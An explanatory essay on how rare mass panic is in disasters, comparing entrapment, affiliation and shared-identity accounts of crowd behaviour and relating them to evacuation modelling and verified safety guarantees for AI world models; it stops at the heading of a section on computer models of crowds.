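# How rare mass panic is in disasters, and what that means for models of crowds and safety guarantees

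## What panic means, and why a model of an evacuation must assume something about it

Many people expect a crowd in danger to fall into mass panic, in which fear spreads from person to person until everyone at once abandons social rules and judgement and stampedes for the exit. Sociologists have looked for mass panic in fires, floods, earthquakes and bombed cities since the 1940s and have seldom found it. The expectation persists in films, emergency plans and some of the engineering literature on simulating building evacuations. It matters most when someone has to decide what to tell a crowd.

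The public transport authority in Newcastle, in the north of England, faced that choice for its underground stations. If a fire starts below ground, staff can only ring a bell, or they can tell passengers what is happening and which way to go. On the popular view of crowds, telling them might start a rush for the stairs. A fire at King's Cross station in London had already killed 31 people in November 1987, according to *King's Cross fire in the London Underground November 18, 1987*.

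Proulx and Sime (1991) evacuated the most complicated station on the Newcastle authority's system five times, changing the information passengers received each time, and described the results in *To Prevent 'Panic' In An Underground Emergency*. Passengers heard only a bell in the first run. The second run added two members of staff, and the third combined the bell with sparse announcements that gave no directions. The fourth used the bell, staff and announcements that told people what to do, and the fifth used the bell and an improved version of those instructions. Proulx and Sime timed how long people took to start moving and how long the station took to clear, and they judged whether people's behaviour suited the situation. The two runs with instructions went quickly and safely. One run per message in a single station is weak evidence about how a crowd behaves in smoke, but it counts against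 the idea that plain instructions are enough to cause a stampede.

### Three meanings of one word

Whether those passengers could have "panicked" depends on what the word means. *The Sociology of Panic* (Quarantelli, 2001) sorts most definitions into two groups. The older group defines panic as an emotion, an extreme and groundless fear. The word comes from the Greek god Pan, who could supposedly cause terror where no threat existed. The other group defines panic as a behaviour, flight in which people ignore even the strongest social rules, as when parents abandon small children to save themselves. The sociologists Ralph Turner and Lewis Killian instead emphasise competition. *Panic Flight in the Social Sciences of Disasters* (Aguirre, 2025) summarises their view that panic arises when each member of a group wants something that none of them can be sure of getting, such as a way through one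 of a few exits.

Fear, rule-breaking and competition can easily occur without one another. A terrified person can stand in line, and someone who shoves towards a door that is about to become impassable may be selfish without being irrational. In *Panic*, Clarke (2002) discusses the television pictures of people running from the falling towers of the World Trade Center, and objects that nobody could call their fear excessive or their running injudicious. He also quotes a construction worker who said of the stairwell that "it was a mass panic", and suggests that survivors who use the word this way are usually describing their feelings rather than anyone's behaviour.

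Whether people panicked in the 1977 fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky depends on what "panic" means. The fire killed 164 people, and the guests in the club's Cabaret Room were the last to hear of it, according to NFPA Journal's *Dinner Disaster* (2021). Clarke relates that they filed out calmly until smoke and flames entered the room. Then some screamed, some pushed and some jumped over tables, but they did not strike the people queuing in front of them or drag them aside. An observer who takes "panic" to mean fear or pushing would have seen it there, but one who takes it to mean trampling over the weak would have seen very little.

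Panic flight here means running from a perceived threat without regard for others, and it is the form of panic that disaster researchers have tried to count. Mass panic is panic flight by many people together, driven by a fear that spreads. Competitive behaviour means pushing, blocking or overtaking others to get out first, which may or may not be irrational. Ordinary flight differs from panic flight in that people still show regard for others. Quarantelli and Dynes (1971) point out in *Images of Disaster Behavior* that most people who leave a dangerous place go on looking after others as they do so. These definitions exclude panic attacks, financial panics, and moral panics, in which a public turns on a group it thinks dangerous.

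The word "panic" often carries two further claims, that the behaviour is irrational and that it is contagious. The sociologist Neil Smelser included irrationality in his definition, "collective flight based on a hysterical belief", which covers investors dumping shares as well as crowds running from fire. Researchers who have studied people caught in fires and disasters object that the behaviour usually makes sense from the person's point of view at the time. On contagion, Quarantelli reports their observation that few spectators join in, even in the rare extreme cases. It seems better to leave both claims out of the definition, because including them would assume the answer to questions the field studies were meant to test.

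### From the crowd mind to the field study

The belief in contagion is older than the field evidence. The French writer Gustave Le Bon argued in *The Crowd* (1895) that people in a crowd catch feelings from each other, lose the power to reason and come to share a single mind. Aguirre notes that Le Bon never discussed panic flight separately, because he used one model of the crowd for every kind of collective behaviour. The psychologist McDougall (1920), in *The Group Mind*, offered a general "collective psychology" and tried to apply it to national character. An early textbook, *Essentials of Social Psychology*, called the mob a monster and panic a mob phenomenon brought on by sudden, overwhelming fear. Yet it still favoured warning people, and praised Napoleon for instructing his officers to tell their men of danger quietly and beforehand.

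At the University of Chicago, Robert Park and Ernest Burgess gave the subject its own chapter, *Collective Behavior*, in what Quarantelli calls the first introductory textbook of sociology. Their view of panic was nearly the reverse of Le Bon's. They called it "the crowd in dissolution", because a crowd has psychological unity, and in a panic that unity is gone and each person looks out for herself. Anyone who models an evacuation has to distinguish these two views, which popular accounts of panic tend to assert together. If frightened people share a mind, they copy each other and may all head for the same door, whereas if the crowd has dissolved, they compete with each other at every door.

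Early accounts of panic relied heavily on anecdote. Richard LaPiere, who wrote the first extended account by a sociologist in 1938, took his examples from journalism and popular stories, though he was careful to avoid the word "irrational". Hadley Cantril's 1940 study of the American radio play about an invasion from Mars became a standard citation for mass panic. But Quarantelli points out that only about 12 per cent of the audience found the story even remotely believable, and that the book's stories of wild flight came from newspapers, not from Cantril's survey.

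Samuel Prince had meanwhile studied a real disaster, the 1917 explosion of a munitions ship in the harbour of Halifax, Nova Scotia, and a few researchers working alone followed his example between the wars. Larger studies began with the bombing of cities. The US Strategic Bombing Survey, established in 1944, examined how German and Japanese civilians had behaved under air attack. According to Clarke, its researchers found little chaos apart from some uncontrolled flight from the Tokyo firestorm.

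In the 1950s the agencies that had to plan for the hazards of new weapons began to pay for research on peacetime disasters. According to Quarantelli and Dynes, the National Opinion Research Center in Chicago ran a disaster project from 1950 to 1954, the National Academy of Sciences and its research council appointed a Committee on Disaster Studies in 1952, and the Disaster Research Center at Ohio State University became the main home of the work from 1963. By 1971 its teams had carried out nearly 100 field studies. The center later moved to the University of Delaware, and by 2002 Quarantelli, one of its founders, put the total near 700. He wrote to Clarke that he could cite "a very few marginal instances" of anything like panic. This is an expert's recollection, not a tally, and Clarke concedes that without a full survey of disasters nobody has statistics on how often panic occurs.

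### The evacuation timeline

Quarantelli and Dynes also observed that officials who expect panic hold back warnings. Fire engineers lay out an evacuation as a timeline, which helps show the effects of a late or vague warning.

An evacuation succeeds if the required time, which is how long everyone needs to get out, is shorter than the available time, which is how long the place stays survivable. Both are measured from the moment the fire starts.

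Each person's share of the required time has four parts. She waits for a cue, which may be a bell, an announcement, a smell of smoke or a neighbour getting up. Then comes the pre-movement time, between that first cue and the moment she starts to leave, when she may be working out whether the alarm is real or looking for her friends. She walks to an exit. If people are arriving there faster than the door lets them through, she queues. So for any one person

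time to get out = wait for a cue + pre-movement time + walking time + queueing time

and the required time is the largest of these sums, the one that belongs to the last person out.

An invented example shows how assumptions about behaviour enter an evacuation model. Suppose a hall holds 600 people and has two doors, each of which lets one person through per second, and smoke makes the hall deadly after 480 seconds. The alarm comes at 60 seconds with a frank announcement. People hesitate for 30 seconds and walk for 20, so they start going through the doors at 110 seconds. The queue takes another 300 seconds to clear, and the last person leaves at 410 seconds, 70 seconds before the hall becomes deadly.

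A planner who fears a rush might order a vague message instead. If people then hesitate for 150 seconds before they move, the last of them needs 530 seconds to get out, and 100 people are still inside at the time limit. But if the planner's fear was justified, and the frank message would have caused pushing that halved the flow through the doors, only 370 people would have got out in time with the frank message, leaving 230 inside.

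On these figures, the frank message leaves fewer people inside on average if the chance of a crush is below about 43 per cent (100 divided by 230), assuming the vague message never causes pushing. To choose between the messages, the planner needs to know how often panic happens, not only that it can, as well as how much pushing slows a door and how long a vague message keeps people in their seats. The drawings of the building don't show any of this.

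Every simulation of an evacuation makes behavioural assumptions, which are premises about how people will act. A model in which everyone starts walking when the alarm sounds assumes a pre-movement time of zero, and one that sends each person to the nearest exit assumes that nobody goes back for a friend. It is hard to say how many engineers assume panic. Aguirre searched a database of publications in 2021 for computer simulations of building evacuations and found 1,580, of which 401 mentioned panic, but he warns that a mention does not always mean that the simulated people behave irrationally.

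### World models and safety guarantees

The planner's problem also arises when software chooses the message or directs people to the exits, and someone wants assurance that it will not get them killed. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that tests alone cannot give enough assurance for safety-critical AI systems, because testers may miss a serious fault. It proposes combining three components. A world model is a mathematical description of the system's surroundings, including people where they matter, that can be used to predict what would happen if the system acted in a given way. A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier checks the system against the specification within the world model and produces a safety guarantee, which is either a proof that the system complies or a bound on the probability that it does not.

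In the invented hall, the world model would contain the doors, the smoke and the 600 people, and the specification might require the hall to be empty by 480 seconds. If the model assumes an orderly crowd, the verifier passes the frank announcement, because the last person is out at 410 seconds. If it assumes a crowd that halves the flow at the doors, the verifier rejects the same announcement, because the last person is out at 710. Both calculations are correct, but the models differ in one assumption about human behaviour, which the verifier cannot test because it works entirely inside the model. A guarantee of this kind can therefore be relied on only as far as that assumption can.

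Dalrymple and colleagues expect that world models will often have to include human behaviour, and they doubt that anyone can model it in a way that is both highly accurate and open to inspection. They give the example of a self-driving car that has covered a million miles safely. That record is good evidence of a low failure rate until other drivers get used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them. For human behaviour, they suggest putting a set of possible behaviours into the model and requiring the system to pass under every one. This is a sensible precaution, though somebody must still decide which behaviours to include. They also answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by noting that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit.

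Some researchers would rather have the system learn its world model from experience. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for learned models that remain open to formal analysis, and points to earlier work in which the error of the simplified model can be measured. But Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, warns that accurate prediction does not by itself make a world model safe, because an error in one part can lead to an unsafe decision. Crowds look like a hard case of this problem because fire drills are much more common than deadly fires. A model could predict nearly every evacuation in its records and still have almost no data on a room where smoke has just reached the only open door.

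## The case that trapped crowds panic

The standard theory of panic, worked out after the Second World War, holds that people flee together when they believe both that serious physical danger is present or very close and that the ways out are few or closing fast. Each belief is necessary, and the two together are enough. Mawson (2005), in *Understanding Mass Panic and Other Collective Responses to Threat and Disaster*, attributes the theory to about a dozen sociologists and psychologists and calls it the entrapment theory. It is narrower and harder to dismiss than McDougall's 1920 claim that sudden danger is enough to rouse each person's instinct of fear and drive him irresistibly to flee.

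The beliefs need not be true. Someone who has never noticed a theatre's back door can feel as trapped as someone whose back door is on fire. Guests who have not heard that the stairs are full of smoke don't feel trapped at all. The psychologists Irving Janis and Howard Leventhal called the feeling of being trapped "perceived entrapment" in 1968, and thought it was the most likely cause of wild flight and trampling. Turner and Killian, whose view of panic as competition Aguirre summarises, added that people who know too little about a threat often feel trapped and so think they must compete at once.

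To panic, people must also think they can still get out. Quarantelli points out that people in a sunken submarine or a collapsed coal mine do not panic, because they see no way out. Flight should therefore be most likely in the short time after people realise the exits are closing and before they conclude the exits have closed.

### Quarantelli and Smelser on the state of the person who flees

In a 1954 article, *The Nature and Conditions of Panic*, Quarantelli described panic as acute fear and a loss of self-control, followed by flight that is "nonsocial" and "nonrational". In his account, people who flee this way disregard their ordinary relationships, and groups do not act together in their established ways.

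By "nonsocial", Quarantelli meant that a person in panic flight stops taking anybody else into account, usually for a very short time. Aguirre cites a 1975 paper in which Quarantelli wrote that such flight is not antisocial. A father who runs out of a burning house without his children has not turned against them, and he stops running when he thinks he is out of danger. "Nonrational" can likewise be read to mean only that the father isn't comparing his options, though running may well be the best one he has.

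Quarantelli (1993) later gave a fuller list of conditions in *Human and Group Behavior in the Emergency Period of Disasters*: a very sudden and direct threat to life in a small space, the belief that one can still escape by one's own actions, and the belief that nobody nearby can help. The last is an important addition to the two beliefs in Mawson's summary. If panic requires this belief, an usher with a torch could prevent panic in a smoky theatre without opening another door, because people would no longer think they were on their own.

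In 1963 Neil Smelser made a "hysterical belief" part of his definition of panic, which placed the irrationality in what people believe. In his theory, an already anxious crowd comes to believe in some general, deadly threat, and its members then abandon their normal dealings with each other to save their lives, property or power. He also thought they must fear that the exits are closing. The theory fits investors who dump shares on a rumour better than it fits an audience in a burning theatre, who are right to believe the fire may kill them. The entrapment theory is stronger without the hysteria, since its conditions can hold for people who understand their situation correctly.

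### Mintz's bottle

The psychologist Alexander Mintz went further and argued that a crowd could block its own exit even if its members felt little fear. In the experiments he reported in *Non-Adaptive Group Behavior* (1951), groups of about 15 to 20 people stood around a large glass bottle, each holding a string tied to a cone inside it. The bottle's neck let out one cone at a time, so two cones that arrived together could jam. Water rose from the bottom, and participants had to get the cones out before they got wet.

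In some runs, Mintz paid each participant a small sum if their cone came out dry and fined them a small amount if it came out wet. In other runs, he offered no money and described the task as a test of how well the group could cooperate. Serious jams occurred in more than half of the runs with individual rewards and fines, and in none of the cooperative runs. Mintz also had accomplices shout and act excited in some of the runs without money, but this made little difference.

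Mintz concluded that the incentives had caused the jams. In a theatre fire, taking turns suits everyone as long as everyone does it. Once a few people push, those who keep waiting are likely to lose their chance to escape, so pushing becomes in their interest too.

A game for pennies can't show how people behave when they might burn to death. Mintz also changed both the money and the purpose he gave for the task at once, so it is hard to know how much each contributed. But the experiment shows that a jam can form without terror, so a blocked door is poor evidence that the people behind it panicked. This weakens the case for simulations that build in panic to reproduce a jam.

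### Two people at a door

Suppose Ann and Ben reach a narrow door at the same moment, and each can either push or wait their turn. The table gives invented figures for Ann's chance of getting out alive. Ben's chances are the same with the names swapped.

| Situation and Ann's choice | Ben waits | Ben pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Time for both to get out, Ann waits | 95% | 30% |
| Time for both to get out, Ann pushes | 90% | 50% |
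| Time for only one, Ann waits | 50% | 10% |
| Time for only one, Ann pushes | 90% | 30% |

When there is time for both, Ann does best to wait if Ben waits, because pushing carries some risk of a fall. If Ben pushes, she does better to push as well. She has to decide without knowing which he will do. Let q be the probability, in her view, that he pushes. Then her chance of getting out, in percentage points, is

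if she waits: 95 − 65q

if she pushes: 90 − 40q

The two are equal when q is 0.2, so Ann does better to push if she thinks there is more than a one in five chance that Ben will. Ben can reason the same way about Ann. If each suspects the other, both push, and each has a 50 per cent chance of getting out of a room that both could have left with little risk.

When there is time for only one of them, trust no longer helps. Ann has a better chance if she pushes, whether Ben waits (90 per cent against 50) or pushes (30 against 10), and the same is true for Ben. So both push and each has a 30 per cent chance, although each would have had 50 per cent if both had waited. When the door has shut for good, every figure in the table falls to zero and pushing gains nothing, as in the submarine.

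Pushing can spread through a crowd in this way without emotion spreading from person to person. Each person who sees someone push has reason to raise her estimate of q, and at some point pushing becomes sensible. On these figures, a steward who convinces people that everyone is taking turns could prevent a jam, while a shout of "don't panic" might help cause one by suggesting that others are about to push. Neither would make much difference once there was time for only one more person to leave.

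According to Aguirre, the sociologists William Feinberg and Norris Johnson objected to Quarantelli's theory because writers on "mass panic" leave it unclear whether they mean many individual panics added together or something that belongs to the crowd as a whole. The example of Ann and Ben bears on this objection because their competition produces a collective failure that neither wants, even if neither panics.

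Suppose Ann, who so far has cared only about herself, now values Ben's survival half as much as her own, and there is time for both to get out. If Ben pushes, waiting is worth 30 plus half of 90 to her, or 75, and pushing is worth 50 plus half of 50, also 75. If she cares about him any more than that, she does best to wait whatever he does. If there is time for only one and Ben waits, waiting is as good for her as pushing only if she values his life as highly as her own. Quarantelli's claim that panic flight is nonsocial means here that this concern for the other person drops to nothing. Whether people push therefore depends a great deal on whether that happens, especially between strangers.

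### Why panic should be rare, and where it should not be

The entrapment theory predicts that panic is rare, because hurricanes and floods usually leave people several ways to escape, time to use them and neighbours who can help. Quarantelli considers panic flight extremely rare in such community disasters, if it occurs at all. He expects the conditions for it to arise more often in a nightclub or hotel fire, where the danger is sudden and everyone is in one small place. However, studies of a nightclub fire and a concert crush found mostly cooperative behaviour.

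A low overall rate can therefore hide a high rate among people who feel trapped. Suppose, for illustration, that one emergency in 100 traps people in the required way and that half of those end in panic flight. A research centre that studied 700 emergencies would expect to find three or four cases, which is roughly consistent with Quarantelli's "very few marginal instances". A planner who used the overall rate of one in 200 for a crowded basement with a single staircase would underestimate the risk by a factor of 100.

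One of the few observations from inside such a room comes from the Tower of London, where a bomb exploded on 17 July 1974. D. D. Smith, a researcher who happened to be there, interviewed the survivors afterwards. Aguirre reports that Smith classed 20 of the 80 people in the room as acting in panic and another 20 as confused, and saw panic in six of the 21 families and groups of friends. These are one observer's judgements about one explosion, but they suggest that panic can be fairly common for a moment when a threat is sudden and close, even though half the people in the room showed neither panic nor confusion.

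### People who stay and soldiers who run

Mawson argues that the two beliefs are not enough to cause flight, because people who hold them often do not flee. Citing a 1951 study by the psychiatrist James Tyhurst, he reports that only 12 to 25 per cent of adults fled when they learned that their apartment house was on fire or that a flash flood was imminent, while the rest moved about aimlessly or did things unrelated to escape. These figures are uncertain, because other summaries of Tyhurst's work give the same range for people who stayed "cool and collected" and describe most of the others as stunned.

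Mawson puts more weight on two radio broadcasts. In the 1938 play about Martians, invaders closed in from several sides, which is close to the situation the theory requires. By his account, 28 per cent of the audience took it for news (Quarantelli gives 12 per cent), and most of those listeners were frightened or excited. Yet the great majority of the frightened listeners contacted relatives and did not flee. In Sweden, after a fictitious bulletin about a leak from a nuclear power station, researchers surveyed 1,089 people and found nobody who had fled. The Swedish case is the weaker test because, as Quarantelli notes, fewer than 10 per cent of the audience believed the bulletin at all.

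A defender of the theory can reply that none of this evidence shows that people held the second belief. A tenant who hears that her building is on fire may accept that she is in danger but assume the stairs will be usable for another ten minutes. Someone who hears on the radio that Martians are surrounding the area may have no particular reason to think her own road is about to close. This reply seems reasonable for Tyhurst's figures but somewhat less convincing for the Martian broadcast, because encirclement was part of the story.

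Soldiers, by contrast, have sometimes fled when they had almost unlimited room to escape. The American military historian S. L. A. Marshall described seven such incidents from the Second World War. According to Mawson, each began when one or a few men ran to the rear for a legitimate or at least understandable reason. The others saw them go and, not knowing the reason, ran too. If no exit was closing, the belief that escape routes are closing can't be necessary for flight.

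Smelser replied that the first runners create the missing belief. A soldier who sees a comrade running wildly takes this as evidence that something terrible is coming and that little time is left to escape, whatever the map shows. Mawson does not think this explanation can be ruled out, and it fits the theory's emphasis on what people believe. But it also makes the theory difficult to refute, because researchers can always infer that the people who ran felt trapped and those who stayed did not. A fair test would establish what people believed about the exits separately from what they did, preferably before anyone knew who had run.

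Others defend the idea of panic by loosening the definition. *The Utility of a Panic Model on Simulating Crowd Disasters* (Ma, Wang and Larrañaga, 2011) notes that panic has no well-accepted definition and adopts a deliberately weak one, disorganisation due to fear. It applies this definition to individuals, treats individual panic as an early form of mass panic, and finds it everywhere in major crowd disasters. But if fear caused the aimless movements that Tyhurst reportedly observed, this definition would count most of those people as panicking, although they never fled. An evacuation model would still have to distinguish them from people who run, because people milling about in a corridor leave the exit empty, while people who all run for it at once may block it.

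## The case that people in danger stay social

The entrapment theory concerns when people flee, and it explains little about why so many frightened people queue, wait for their relatives or stop to help up a stranger who has fallen. Researchers have proposed three explanations. People may keep following rules, including new ones they work out on the spot. Danger may draw them towards people and places they know. Or it may turn a crowd of strangers into a group whose members look after one another.

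Rules, affiliation and shared identity can all produce the same orderly queue, but they would affect Ann and Ben at the narrow door differently. Rules lead Ann to expect that Ben will queue, as people do at doors. Her estimate q of the chance that he will push therefore stays low, and she does best to wait even if she doesn't care about him. Affiliation changes what she wants, because if Ben is her husband, she gains little by getting out without him. A shared identity makes her care about Ben even though they have never met.

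Even slight concern for a stranger matters a good deal when there is time for both to leave. Suppose Ann values Ben's survival at a fraction w of her own. On the invented figures for that case, she does best to wait as long as q is below

(5 + 65w) / (25 + 25w)

When w is zero, this threshold is the one in five chance worked out earlier. When w is one tenth, she should wait unless she thinks the chance that Ben will push is above about 42 per cent. But if there is time for only one of them, she still has a reason to push whatever he does. A mechanism that makes strangers care slightly about each other could therefore prevent many needless jams but still fail in the last seconds before an exit closes.

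### Old rules and new ones

Norris Johnson, one of Quarantelli's critics, argued in the 1980s that everyday roles and rules still shape what people do in an emergency. Drury, Cocking and Reicher (2009), in *Everyone for themselves?*, call this the normative approach. They grant that it seems to explain mundane features of escapes from fires, such as routine courtesy, respect for the elderly and conventional behaviour by men and women. On this account, a waiter shows diners out because they are his customers, whether or not he feels any special warmth towards them.

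Few people have a habit to follow when smoke comes under a theatre door. Turner and Killian's emergent norm theory is meant to explain what they do instead. In an unfamiliar situation, people mill about, talk to each other and watch anyone who seems to know what is going on. Someone proposes leaving the bags or letting the children go first, others adopt the idea, and soon they disapprove of anyone who ignores it. A crowd could also come to accept pushing this way, if the first few people push and nobody objects. Aguirre even includes new norms in his definition of panic, which makes panic a form of social behaviour, almost the opposite of what Quarantelli meant by the word in 1954.

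Drury and colleagues object that citing norms only redescribes what people did unless the explanation includes a principle for when each rule applies. A researcher can always name a rule afterwards that fits what a crowd did. Drury and colleagues also doubt that everyday rules can explain why strangers risk their lives to help each other. Turner and Killian's theory offers an answer to this doubt, because a new rule can demand more of people than an old one. It offers only a partial answer to the objection about redescription. If new rules begin in talk and example, a researcher with a recording could look for the proposed rule and check whether people followed it, though interviews years later would seldom be good enough. The theory also seems to imply that people who have only a few seconds to react to danger have no time to agree on new rules and must fall back on old ones.

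### Moving towards the familiar

Mawson thinks "fight or flight" misdescribes how people usually respond to danger. He argues that they seek out familiar people and places, even if this means staying in danger or walking into it. He cites the psychiatrist John Bowlby, who observed that frightened children and young animals run towards a parent or a safe place as well as away from the threat. Mawson also cites wartime England, where parents hampered the evacuation of the cities by keeping their children at home. During the raids on London, children showed no particular distress at violent scenes if a parent was with them, and only those separated from their parents became seriously disturbed. He concludes that people find separation harder to bear than physical danger.

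On this account, people who flee are also going towards something. Whether people flee, and how desperately, depends on how serious they think the danger is and on where their "attachment figures" are, the relatives, friends or comrades they feel safe with. Mawson uses these two factors to distinguish four kinds of response.

| Perceived danger | Attachment figures present | Attachment figures absent |
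|---|---|---|
| Mild (anxiety) | People draw closer together and stay, as in most community disasters | People leave in an orderly way for somewhere familiar, as tourists do in a mild disaster |
| Severe (fear or terror) | People usually stay together, and if they leave they go as families or neighbours; seasoned troops occasionally panic at a new weapon | People flee intensely towards distant family or home, which observers often call mass panic, as in some theatre fires |

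Mawson accepts that people in the last of these situations run and sometimes compete fiercely, but he disputes the reason. He also disputes why soldiers fled when they had almost unlimited room to escape. Smelser thought the sight of running comrades had convinced them that time was short. Mawson suggests that they thought their comrades were abandoning them, and ran to keep up. A soldier who fears the enemy should run to the nearest safe ground, whereas one who fears being left behind should follow his comrades, even if they are heading elsewhere. Marshall's incidents don't show which explanation is right, because the first men to run went to the rear, and either fear would have led the others there.

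The weak point of the affiliation account is that seeking familiar people and places is hard to tell apart from fleeing danger. Almost anyone who gets out of a burning nightclub will ring their family or go home. Mawson takes this as a sign of what they were seeking all along, but a person who had simply run from the flames would do the same. Aguirre treats it as an open question whether people in a mass flight are running from the hazard or towards support. To settle it, researchers would need a building with several exits, where people's companions and their familiar way out lie in a different direction from the nearest door.

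### The fire at Summerland

The fire at Summerland, a leisure centre at Douglas on the Isle of Man, was fairly close to such a test. About 3,000 holidaymakers were there when it broke out on the evening of 2 August 1973, and 50 people died. Jonathan Sime, the psychologist who later helped run the evacuations of the Newcastle underground station, studied police accounts from 500 survivors. His thesis, *Escape Behavior in Fires* (Sime, 1984), compared affiliation with the "panic" view, which he thought fire regulations took for granted. If the panic view was right, the crowd should have competed for the exits as a uniform mass, with little regard for the ties between people. Under the affiliation view, people with close ties should have looked for each other and then tried to leave together.

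Mawson reports that about half of the people in the sample who started apart from their group escaped with the rest of it, and 73 per cent escaped with at least one member. People who were alone tried to regroup only if they had family in the building. Staying together also put people at risk, since groups in one bar were slower to leave than people on their own, and some of their members died.

Sime also studied the routes 75 people took out of that bar, the Marquee Showbar. Most of those who were apart from their group used the entrance they knew, while the restaurant staff left by the fire exit staircase, their usual route to work. He concluded that designers should not count on people using an emergency exit they have never used. His other samples, of 41 people in 14 house fires and 33 survivors of a hotel fire, gave similar results, and overall he found that affiliation fitted the evidence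 much better than panic did.

That comparison seems sound, because a crowd in which every tie had broken would not have sorted itself by family on the way out. Summerland less clearly supports affiliation over rules and roles as an explanation. The staff who took the fire stairs were following their working routine as well as a familiar path, and a mother who searches for her child may be doing what she thinks a mother must. Many of the lone people had also placed themselves near the main entrance before the fire, so the door they knew was often the closest one. Sime studied the ties people had brought with them, so his results don't show how strangers treated each other.

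### Strangers with a common fate

In 2003, some carriages came loose from a train outside Grantham in England, stranding their passengers on the line, where another train might have hit them. One passenger, a daily commuter, told Drury and colleagues that in a normal packed carriage one or two people might be talking. After the accident, the passengers grouped together. Drury and colleagues describe this as a physical crowd, whose members only share a space, becoming a psychological crowd, whose members think of themselves as "we".

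Their explanation comes from self-categorisation theory, which holds that people can think of themselves as separate individuals or as members of a group, depending on the situation. Sharing a common fate can lead them to think of themselves as a group. Once Ann counts Ben as one of "us", she treats his safety as partly her own concern, even if she doesn't know or like him. Drury and Reicher had seen something similar in studies of crowd conflict, where people who felt that an opposing group was treating them all alike came to see themselves as one group. In their account, a shared danger such as a fire or rising water has the same effect in a disaster.

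The account also allows for disorder. The University of Sussex's project description, *Effects of social identity on responses to mass emergency evacuation (ESRC project)*, presents shared identity as a way to explain when people cooperate in an evacuation and when everyone acts alone. One woman at an overcrowded beach party in Brighton saw no danger from the incoming tide. She felt part of something at the start of the day, but by the end she thought that, apart from her own friends, "the others were the enemy".

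She was one of 21 people whom Drury and colleagues interviewed about 11 emergencies, including two sinking cruise ships and the crush at the Hillsborough football stadium in 1989. They put the 12 who spoke clearly of unity with strangers in a "high-identification" group and the other nine in a "low-identification" group. Eleven of the 12 reported a shared sense of danger, compared with six of the nine. Eight of the 12 said they had helped someone, compared with three of the nine, and the same numbers mentioned that others kept to everyday rules. This last result is hard to explain with the normative approach, because if rules simply persisted, they should have done so whether or not people felt united.

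Nobody measured shared identity during the emergencies. Survivors described it afterwards, in one case more than 30 years after a hotel fire in 1971. They may also have shaped their accounts to look good. A man whom a stranger pulled from the water has good reason to feel united with the others afterwards, and in that case the help would have produced the sense of unity.

Drury and colleagues reply that they asked about help before they asked about unity, and that many of the high-identification group brought up unity unprompted. They add that people have less reason to lie about queueing than about heroism, and that a wish to look good would not explain why the two groups differed. These are reasonable answers to the charge that the interviewers steered survivors or that survivors flattered themselves, but they don't establish whether the help or the unity came first.

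Another possible explanation is that some people simply had more to say. The high-identification group also more often reported that individuals had panicked (83 per cent against 44) and that someone had been selfish towards them (33 per cent against 22). Drury and colleagues count the panic figures in their favour, since they expected people who felt united to see panic only in isolated individuals. But a talkative group would produce much the same pattern. The researchers concede that interviews are better evidence of what survivors felt and wanted to say than of what happened, and that the theory needs studies that also measure behaviour.

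Drury and Cocking (2007), in *The mass psychology of disasters and emergency evacuations*, recommend appealing to a crowd's collective spirit, because they hold that people evacuate more effectively the more they identify with each other. If that identification instead comes from helping, a steward might do better to give people something useful to do for each other.

### Where the accounts disagree

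Three comparisons could help to distinguish the accounts. The table shows what each account seems to imply, though not all supporters have taken a position on every point.

| Situation | Rules and roles | Affiliation | Shared identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers in severe danger | They keep to familiar rules, and staff help because it is their job | Each makes for distant family or home, perhaps competitively | They help each other once they see the danger as common |
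| Visitors compared with residents | Visitors follow whoever seems to be in charge | Visitors leave and residents stay | Little difference if both feel the same threat |
| Companions who get separated | People search if they think it is their duty | Anyone with a close tie searches before leaving | People may search, but also cooperate with the strangers around them |

The sharpest disagreement is over strangers. In the accounts Drury and colleagues collected, most of the help was between people who were not friends or family. This is hard to reconcile with Mawson's prediction that frightened people among strangers will flee. Mawson observes that soldiers far from home grow fiercely attached to one another, so he could reply that new attachments form under threat. But if attachments can form within minutes on a sinking ship, affiliation is hard to distinguish from shared identity.

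The interviews also offer weak evidence that shared identity may break down when people no longer expect to escape or die together. At the Accra stadium in Ghana in 2001, most of the exits were locked when police fired tear gas, and locked gates also held people back in the Bradford stadium fire of 1985. The one survivor interviewed from each of these disasters fell into the low-identification group. Two people are far too few to establish anything, and three of the four interviewees from the crush at Hillsborough were in the high-identification group. Still, the two cases fit what we would expect from the sums for Ann and Ben when only some people can get through the door.

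Kim, Song and Nie (2026), in *Avoid All the Competitive Ones*, analysed questionnaires from 124 adults who had taken part in a routine fire drill at an education centre on the outskirts of Seoul. Most had no close companions with them, and the organisers had advised those who knew each other well not to leave together. When the alarm sounded, participants walked to a lift that held up to 30 people and rode down three floors. Afterwards, they reported how far they had helped others, for example by giving up a place in the lift.

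Kim and colleagues found that a scale they call altruistic intent predicted reported helping better than any other single measure, with a correlation of 0.49. People who strongly wanted to beat others at all costs reported less helping, although this link appeared only after the researchers controlled for other traits. Competing to improve oneself was associated with more reported helping overall, but also with a weaker link between an altruistic disposition and reported helping.

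The drill is a poor test of what strangers do in severe danger, because the participants were not in danger. Mawson's typology also predicts orderly behaviour when strangers face a mild threat. Kim and colleagues did not measure shared identity, and their "intent" scale measures attitudes to helping in general, so the result may partly reflect that people who think of themselves as helpful also say they helped. The result still suggests that people in the same crowd, hearing the same alarm, may differ a good deal in how ready they are to give way, which all three accounts tend to neglect.

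Mawson reports that people who flee a disaster area tend to have no ties to it. This fits the affiliation account, but tourists also have somewhere else to go and no house to protect. The shared identity account explains less here, because research on it has concentrated on groups that form during an emergency. Hart, Stevenson and Kellezi (2026), in *Manchester stands united*, point out that this research has yet to address how long-standing local identities shape people's responses. They interviewed 18 residents of Greater Manchester about the 2017 bombing of a concert there, and found that people drew on an idea of the city as diverse and enduring. None of them had been at the concert, so the study concerns how a city copes afterwards. If an existing identity also helps people act together during an attack, residents would have an advantage over visitors that doesn't depend on attachment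 to particular people.

Summerland is the best evidence on what people do when they are separated from their companions, and shared identity explains little of it. A father who has lost his children won't stop looking for them because the strangers around him are helpful. It is less clear whether he goes back out of attachment or duty. Mawson counts friends as attachment figures, so attachment should lead people to look for friends as well as family. But lone people tried to regroup only if they had family in the building, which fits duty at least as well. Either way, a steward who can truthfully tell the father that his children are already outside will probably get him to the exit sooner than one who appeals to his solidarity with the crowd.

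## How computer models represent frightened crowds

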